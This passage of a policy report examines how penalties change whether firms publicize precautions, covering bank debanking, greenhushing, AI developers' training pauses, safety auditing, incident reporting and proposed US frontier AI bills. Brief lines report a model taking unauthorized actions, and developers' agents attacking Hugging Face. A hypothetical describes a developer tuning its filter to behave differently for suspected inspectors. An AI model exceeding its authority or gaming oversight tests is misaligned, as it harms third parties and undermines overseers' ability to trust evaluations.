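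Brookings' *Gas, guns, and governments* estimates that Texas borrowers will pay an extra $300 million to $500 million in interest on the $31.8 billion they borrowed in the first eight months. That is roughly $9 to $16 for every $1,000 borrowed. Taxpayers therefore bear part of the cost of penalizing the banks.

At first the banks kept their policies and gave up a lucrative market, which led Garrett and Ivanov to conclude that they valued the policies more than the business. The banks began to return on a limited scale in May 2022, but the researchers could not establish whether the banks or the state had changed position. The large banks had plenty of customers outside Texas, so a smaller bank that depended on Texas cities might have given in sooner.

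*From Boardrooms to Courtrooms*, an article in a student law journal, reports that Texas withdrew billions of dollars from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, under one of the 2021 laws, and let the company do business with the state again only after it left two climate organizations. BlackRock could have made this public gesture without changing how it invested, so leaving is better evidence that the penalty changed what the company said than what it did.

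Federal officials took up the same complaint in 2025. In August President Trump ordered bank regulators to look for "debanking", which includes refusing customers because the bank objects to their lawful business for political reasons. In December the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published preliminary findings on nine large banks. It criticized policies from 2020 to 2023 that restricted services to lawful industries, including firearms, coal, and oil and gas, or required extra approval before serving them.

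A written policy makes such a review easier, but the president's order covered past and informal practices as well as current, formal ones. A bank that had deleted its policy in 2022 but kept quietly refusing gun makers would still have been at risk. When an authority looks for the conduct itself, firms have less reason to hide a restriction and more reason to drop it.

### Climate goals that companies keep to themselves

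Some companies stay cautious but stop talking about it. This practice is called *greenhushing*, and Knowledge at Wharton introduced a 2026 working paper on it under the heading "When Firms Do More Than They Say". In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed about 1,200 large companies and found that nearly a quarter of those with science-based climate targets did not plan to publicize them. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts similar silence from firms with good reputations.

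The survey shows that a company can set goals without publicizing them, but it is weak evidence about official penalties. South Pole, which sells climate services, asked companies about their plans but did not check their emissions. A company may also stay quiet because it fears activists or expects to miss its target. If it expects to miss, its silence is an early sign of less caution, since outsiders won't notice when it gives up.

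### Anthropic's pauses after it dropped its pledge

On November 30, after Anthropic's disputes with the Department of War and the Commerce Department, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse. This is evidence against the idea that penalties make firms less cautious or quieter, because the effect should be clearest at Anthropic.

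*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better security around the model and better *alignment*, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. No incident had prompted the delay, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up almost half of it.

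The company had already paused once that year. Over the summer, it stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had thus paused twice within ten months of deleting its promise to pause, which someone judging its caution by the framework alone would not have expected.

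The November delay also goes against the company's argument in June that a pause by a single laboratory would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). Amodei still considered stopping AI development infeasible, but now thought the industry should slow down. His essay announcing the delay, which ran to more than 4,000 words, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organizations, and for blocking the training of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. He published it 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors might have been especially unhappy about a delay.

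Anthropic may also have had commercial motives for the announcement. Rules that bind every developer would help a company that has already slowed down, and a reputation for safety attracts customers. Outsiders also can't check when Anthropic would otherwise have started training. But the company was clearly not trying to avoid attention.

Anthropic might have paused earlier or for longer without the penalties, so the delay doesn't show that they had no effect. The delay also differs from the kinds of restraint that officials had attacked. The Department of War objected to limits on its own use of Claude, and no authority had objected to slower training. A company can learn to avoid one kind of restriction and remain cautious elsewhere.

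Anthropic is also a poor guide to other developers. It has built its reputation on caution, it had won a major ruling against the Department of War in August, and it had enough money to absorb a delay. A small company that sells mainly to the military has none of these advantages. If what happened to Anthropic led such a company not to write a restriction, it would have no reason to announce the decision, and researchers would have no record of it.

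OpenAI revealed a training pause before Anthropic revealed its own, so at least two leading developers slowed down in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against the year before. An expert told Fortune that stricter rules might protect OpenAI's lead by burdening its competitors, and that the request might help show regulators and investors that the company took safety seriously after the Hugging Face attack.

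OpenAI was under pressure for the harm its agents had caused, so it had good reason to become more careful and to say so. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War pushed it to be less cautious, and its two military bans are the restrictions to check for any loosening. It had kept both through early December and lost the department's business as a result.

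## How could regulators avoid discouraging caution?

In the earlier worked example, a developer gained 15 in trust by writing its limit down but lost 25 through extra disputes, so it was better off staying silent. A regulator can change that result by questioning safeguards as often as written limits, by making disputes less damaging, or by giving credit for caution. If testing raised the chance of a dispute over a safeguard from 5% to 15%, the developer would lose only 15 through extra disputes and break even. It would also break even if fairer procedures cut the loss per dispute from 100 to 60. Lawmakers have tried or proposed seven remedies that work in these ways, though each could also protect a firm that only pretends to be careful.

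### A minimum duty for every developer

If the law makes every developer address the same risks, a company can no longer avoid scrutiny by saying nothing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act partly do this by requiring companies to publish a safety framework, but they leave most of its contents to the company, so a vague promise is still safer than a precise one. A common minimum would specify some of the contents for every company.

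The EU's ban on "nudification" apps is a simple minimum of this kind, because it applies whether or not a company has its own rule against such images. For frontier AI more broadly, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks. The remaining disagreement is about who decides what goes into them. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, California's November recommendations also called for the state to set baseline standards.

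A leading developer could lobby for a minimum standard that matches what it already does and that smaller rivals can't afford. It could also do only the minimum where it would otherwise have done more.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, shows what a minimum standard for AI might contain. Two House members introduced it on July 23, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a Commerce Department official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Every frontier developer would also have to publish each new model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Birch would then have to describe its limits in the same kind of document as Alder, and an official could compare the two.

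However, the July bill's main test is broad. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about that for almost any powerful model. A narrower minimum standard would work better for face identification. Regulators could cap the rate at which a model identifies strangers and let each company choose how to stay below the cap.

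### Testing safeguards directly

Direct testing lets officials judge Birch's filter and Alder's ban by the same standard, provided the tester also checks whether Alder enforces the ban.

Outside testing of this kind already happens. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute tried to break Fable 5's defences before Fable 5 was released. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a "trust but verify" approach and legal protection for outside evaluators. The White House's new AI task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

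The number of tests matters. If a tester tries 30 photographs on Birch's model and the filter refuses all 30, the tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 10% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 refusals in a row. Even then, the result covers only requests like the ones the tester tried, and a determined user will try others. A proper test therefore needs several kinds of access:

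- **The live product,** through accounts that the company can't recognize as a tester's.
- **The model without its filter,** which shows what a bypass would release. The dispute over Fable 5 turned largely on this question.
- **Settings and logs,** which show whether Birch has switched its filter off for a large customer and whether Alder has ever closed an account for breaking its ban.
- **Staff and internal test results,** including tests that the company chose not to publish.

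In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognized laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. An AI developer could similarly strengthen its filter for accounts it suspects belong to inspectors, so inspectors need anonymous accounts as well as official ones.

A developer could also shop for a lenient auditor. The July bill would license the auditors of the largest developers, which it calls independent verification organizations, and give them access to unredacted records at any time. That is far more access than OpenAI gave the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an auditor would lose its licence if models it verified proved inadequately protected. It could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix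 it adequately. This would discourage lenient audits, but it would also give auditors a reason to list every weakness they can think of, and a prosecutor could later quote the list against the developer.

The government could run the tests itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. But it also warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the agency behind it. A government tester may also come under pressure from colleagues who want to buy the product without its limits.

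### Protecting good-faith precautions and reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground, but the warning reached only United's pilots. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting such mistakes. Pilots had reason not to confide in an agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the programme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976.

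NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot:

- reported to NASA within ten days,
- broke the rule inadvertently,
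- did not commit a crime, cause an accident or show a lack of competence, and
- had no violation on record from the previous five years.

The system protects individuals but not airlines, which have to use a separate FAA programme. It also excludes accidents, when investigators most need candour. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is.

Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects precautions instead of reports. A European platform that hosts users' posts is not liable for illegal ones unless it knows about them and fails to act quickly. Under Article 7, it does not lose this exemption solely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, as long as it does so diligently and in good faith. Such a rule would have helped Prodigy. A platform can still be liable under EU law if it finds an illegal post and ignores it, whereas American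 courts read Section 230 as protecting the platform even then.

A firm could abuse either protection, by reporting a deliberate violation as an accident or by publishing a ban for show and then claiming good faith. The FAA's conditions and the word "diligent" in Article 7 are meant to prevent this. A company like xAI, which had a written rule but allegedly removed the safeguards behind it, would have trouble meeting these requirements.

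For AI, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a voluntary, anonymous database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on NASA's system, with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Compulsory disclosure matters because firms withhold information about failures. For example, *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) notes that telecom operators are often reluctant to disclose AI failures and that voluntary databases miss many of them.

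Anonymity is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. Anyone who read an anonymous report about hundreds of agents attacking another company would soon guess which developer the agents came from. AI developers therefore need anonymity less than they need limits on how authorities may use their reports.

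The July version of FRONTIER would do nearly the opposite of what NASA does. Developers would send incident reports to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could choose to receive copies and then seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The summary of that version mentions no reduced penalty for a developer that reports its own failure.

A better rule would stop plaintiffs from using a developer's warning, ban or prompt report to prove that it was negligent, while leaving the underlying facts open to investigation. Rule 407 already does this for precautions taken after an injury, and Congress could extend it to earlier ones. California could then still sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, but it could not cite the company's years of warnings to show that the attack was foreseeable. The protection should apply only if the developer took reasonable steps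 after giving the warning. Otherwise a company could gain protection by announcing a danger and doing nothing about it. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues against a blanket safe harbour for severe harm, because liability enforces a developer's other duties.

### Credit for documented caution

A regulator can also reward caution directly with smaller penalties or lighter supervision. The EPA's Audit Policy and the Commerce Department's export-control guidelines do this for firms that report their own violations.

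If regulators give credit for documented caution, developers could produce the documents without being cautious. A regulator that gives credit for a signed commitment may reward a careless company that signed over a careful one that refused, which would repeat the original mistake of judging developers by the evidence that is easiest to read.

The main example of such credit in AI is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The AI Act binds all five companies whether or not they signed. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the act, while non-signatories have to show this by other adequate means.

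In guidelines from the same month, the Commission said it would concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. It expects other companies to explain how their measures meet the act's requirements, for example by comparing them with the code. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A developer that commits in writing therefore gets less attention, as Maxwell and Decker's model of responsive regulation predicts.

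The promise about fines is weaker. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount, but the act does not specify how much they should reduce the fine. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million, and its lawyer could not tell it whether signing would save €300 million or nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2001 policy on cooperation had the same weakness. A stated percentage reduction, like the Audit Policy's, would give a developer something to rely on.

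The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to show whether it treats signatories and non-signatories differently in practice. A fair test would compare how it responds to similar failures by a signatory and by a company like Meta.

### Separating buying from punishing

A government customer should be free to reject a supplier's terms, but that rejection should not be grounds for excluding the supplier from unrelated business. At a hearing in July 2026, the government's lawyer accepted part of this distinction when he agreed that forbidding a bank to use Claude for work unrelated to any government contract would be an exercise of regulatory power.

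Federal purchasing rules have long made a similar distinction. An agency may bar a contractor from future work only "for the Government's protection and not for purposes of punishment". It may bar a company that has defrauded the government, to protect future contracts, but it may not bar a company to frighten other suppliers.

A supplier could exploit this protection by waiting until an agency depends on its product and then demanding new limits. It could also accept the agency's terms but build a hidden limit into the product. The protection should therefore cover only limits that the supplier states before the agency commits to the product.

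Congress has considered a rule that closely fits the Anthropic dispute. As of late July, next year's defence bill included a proposal to stop officials from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. The proposal became more important in September, when the D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion on that ground.

If Congress changed only § 3252, the department could exclude the next company under § 4713. Officials could also cite the risk of hidden limits instead of the refused term. To prevent that, Congress would have to require evidence about the product itself, such as a failed test or signs of tampering.

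### Reasoned orders that cover comparable products

A regulator that restricts a product should normally give notice, consider the developer's reply and publish its reasons. It should also explain how it has treated products that carry the same risk. A developer that knows the reasons can fix the problem or challenge the order, and its competitors can see that the product was restricted because of a specific failure, not because the developer was candid.

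American agencies already follow much of this procedure when they make general rules. They publish a proposal, take comments and explain the result. But Congress exempted export controls from most of these requirements, which is partly why the Commerce Department could act against Anthropic in June without publishing its order.

Members of both parties objected. A group of House members asked the department which "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had applied, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In August, five Democratic senators followed with a letter about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). An informal request can be even harder to contest, because a developer that agrees to it has no order to challenge in court. OpenAI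 limited its release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, and the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's later "green light" turned such approval into a regular practice.

Developers could abuse a right to advance notice by rushing out a release before the order takes effect, or by fixing only the example that regulators describe. Published reasons could also teach attackers how to bypass a filter. Regulators can deal with these problems by acting before they give notice in an emergency, and by removing technical details from the reasons they publish.

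The July version of FRONTIER contains a detailed procedure for emergencies involving AI. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, subject to these conditions:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Preliminary determination | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Expires after | 45 days | 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding |

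The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger was too urgent. Every order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to end it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

Under this procedure, Anthropic would have known in June what evidence the department had and how to satisfy it. The time limits would have made no difference, since the controls lasted only 18 days. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials might avoid the procedure by giving another reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

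The procedure also lacks a clear rule about comparable products. Anthropic's best argument was that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk has an exception for information publicly available in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". GPT-5.5 is a foundation model, so Anthropic could not have relied on that exception. A simple improvement would be to require the secretary to list comparable models and explain why the order leaves them out.

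### A test for pretext

Officials can ask who gains from a restriction and whether a narrower one would protect people equally well, since they can't directly observe a developer's motives. Courts and competition authorities already ask such questions, as they did about Vyera's restrictions on Daraprim and Apple's tracking prompt.

The answers suggest different responses:

| | A narrower limit would protect people equally well | No narrower limit would |
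|---|---|---|
| **The developer gains an advantage over rivals** | Require the narrower limit, as with Apple's prompt | Keep the limit, but let a neutral body decide on rivals' access, as the CREATES Act does for drugs |
| **The developer gains no such advantage** | Suggest the narrower limit | Leave the limit alone |

A firm can make a self-serving restriction look sincere by accepting some cost, as Vyera did when its sales fell. It can also ban uses that no customer wants and call this restraint. But almost any caution brings some benefit, such as a better reputation, so an official who treated every benefit as proof of bad faith would condemn almost every careful company.

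In AI, regulators could usefully apply the test to the common contract term that forbids customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such terms. The term protects the developer from competition, but it may also improve safety, since a copied model might lack the original's safeguards. A narrower version could forbid only the training of models without comparable safeguards. By this test, Anthropic seems more sincere about its two military bans, because they put a large contract at risk and kept no competitor out of the market.

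The same questions apply to authorities. The Department of War, for example, could simply have ended its contract with Anthropic. Courts ordinarily presume that officials have acted properly, so an official pretext is hard to expose, though that may be changing. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents the kinds of official conduct that have led courts to stop applying this presumption to the current administration.

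### How the three bills in Congress compare

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan had revised FRONTIER. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Three House members, one of them a Republican, had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

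| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common minimum | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

MONITOR and SAFE AI would do the most to reduce what developers gain by staying silent about dangers. If officials examine every advanced model before release, they learn less from a developer's announcement of a danger, because they might have found it anyway. Drug makers are already in this position. But a licensing authority also has more opportunity to demand extra precautions from whichever company can most easily provide them, as in the ratchet model. FRONTIER creates less of that risk, but without binding standards it leaves developers more room to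 write vague frameworks.

SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This favours real caution over careful wording, because a company would pay for the harm whatever it had promised. Liability could also recreate the problem Arlen identified, in which a firm that monitors its own agents closely finds more incidents to pay for. A stated reduction in liability for incidents the developer finds and reports itself would address this.

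SAFE AI's timing is a weakness because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most other measures would start only after 18 months. Officials could therefore halt a model before anyone had set the standards that would make such a decision predictable. Bureau of AI raises a related concern that nobody has defined what evidence should trigger the emergency powers in the federal and California proposals. SAFE AI's sponsors promise due process and "targeted" emergency authority, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but the details of that process will matter as much as the authority itself.

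The bills have also moved away from overriding state law. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. A cautious developer would therefore still have to consider how each state attorney general might use the developer's publications.

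FRONTIER's July limits on emergency orders would not have helped Anthropic against the Department of War, because the department did not base its designation on catastrophic risk. Developers would still need the separate rule on contract terms.

### One procedure for a ban and a filter

Suppose a new law applies to every company whose model can identify strangers from photographs. It sets two maximums, one for ordinary use and one for determined misuse. Alder still relies on its written ban, and Birch on its filter and staff review.

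Both companies first file the same form, which covers what they forbid, how they enforce it and what their own tests found. A licensed tester then visits each company and checks a random sample of 100,000 image requests. Next, the tester opens ordinary accounts and tries to identify as many strangers as possible before the company intervenes.

| | Legal maximum | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
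| Strangers identified per 100,000 ordinary requests | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Strangers the tester identifies before the company intervenes | 100 | 250 | 40 |

The two companies do about equally well in ordinary use, since chance could easily explain a difference of ten. Comparing how much misuse each had caught would have made Birch look worse, because its staff search harder for it.

Alder fails the second test because it took nine days to notice the tester's accounts. The regulator sends Alder the result, explains what would satisfy the law and allows 14 days for a reply. Alder adds an automatic check and, when retested, stops the tester after 30 identifications. The regulator publishes its decision together with the results for similar products. Alder keeps its ban throughout because the regulator objected only to how slowly the company enforced it.

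The interior ministry then complains that the ban obstructs the police. Alder sells no identification service, so the ban gives it no advantage over rivals. The ministry suggests a narrower ban, with an exception for searches that a judge has approved. Alder replies that it can't verify court orders from dozens of countries. The ministry may find this unconvincing and look for another supplier, but it can't ask the safety regulator to punish Alder, and it can't tell other agencies to stop using Alder's products.

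Meanwhile, Birch discovers that an engineer switched off the filter for one customer for three days. It reports the lapse within the deadline, and the regulator cuts its fine by 75%, a discount it had announced in advance. If the tester had found the lapse first, Birch would have paid the full fine.

The procedure also changes the developer's original calculation. Suppose the regulator now contests bans and filters with the same probability, 0.15, and a dispute costs 40 instead of 100. Trust is still worth 15, and expected fines are still 30 before any reduction.

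| | Writes the limit | Stays silent and uses a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Before | −45 | −35 |
| Under the common procedure | −21 | −36 |

Staying silent costs almost the same as before, but writing the limit down now costs much less. At this dispute cost, staying silent would again be the better choice only if the regulator were at least 37.5 percentage points more likely to contest a ban than a filter.
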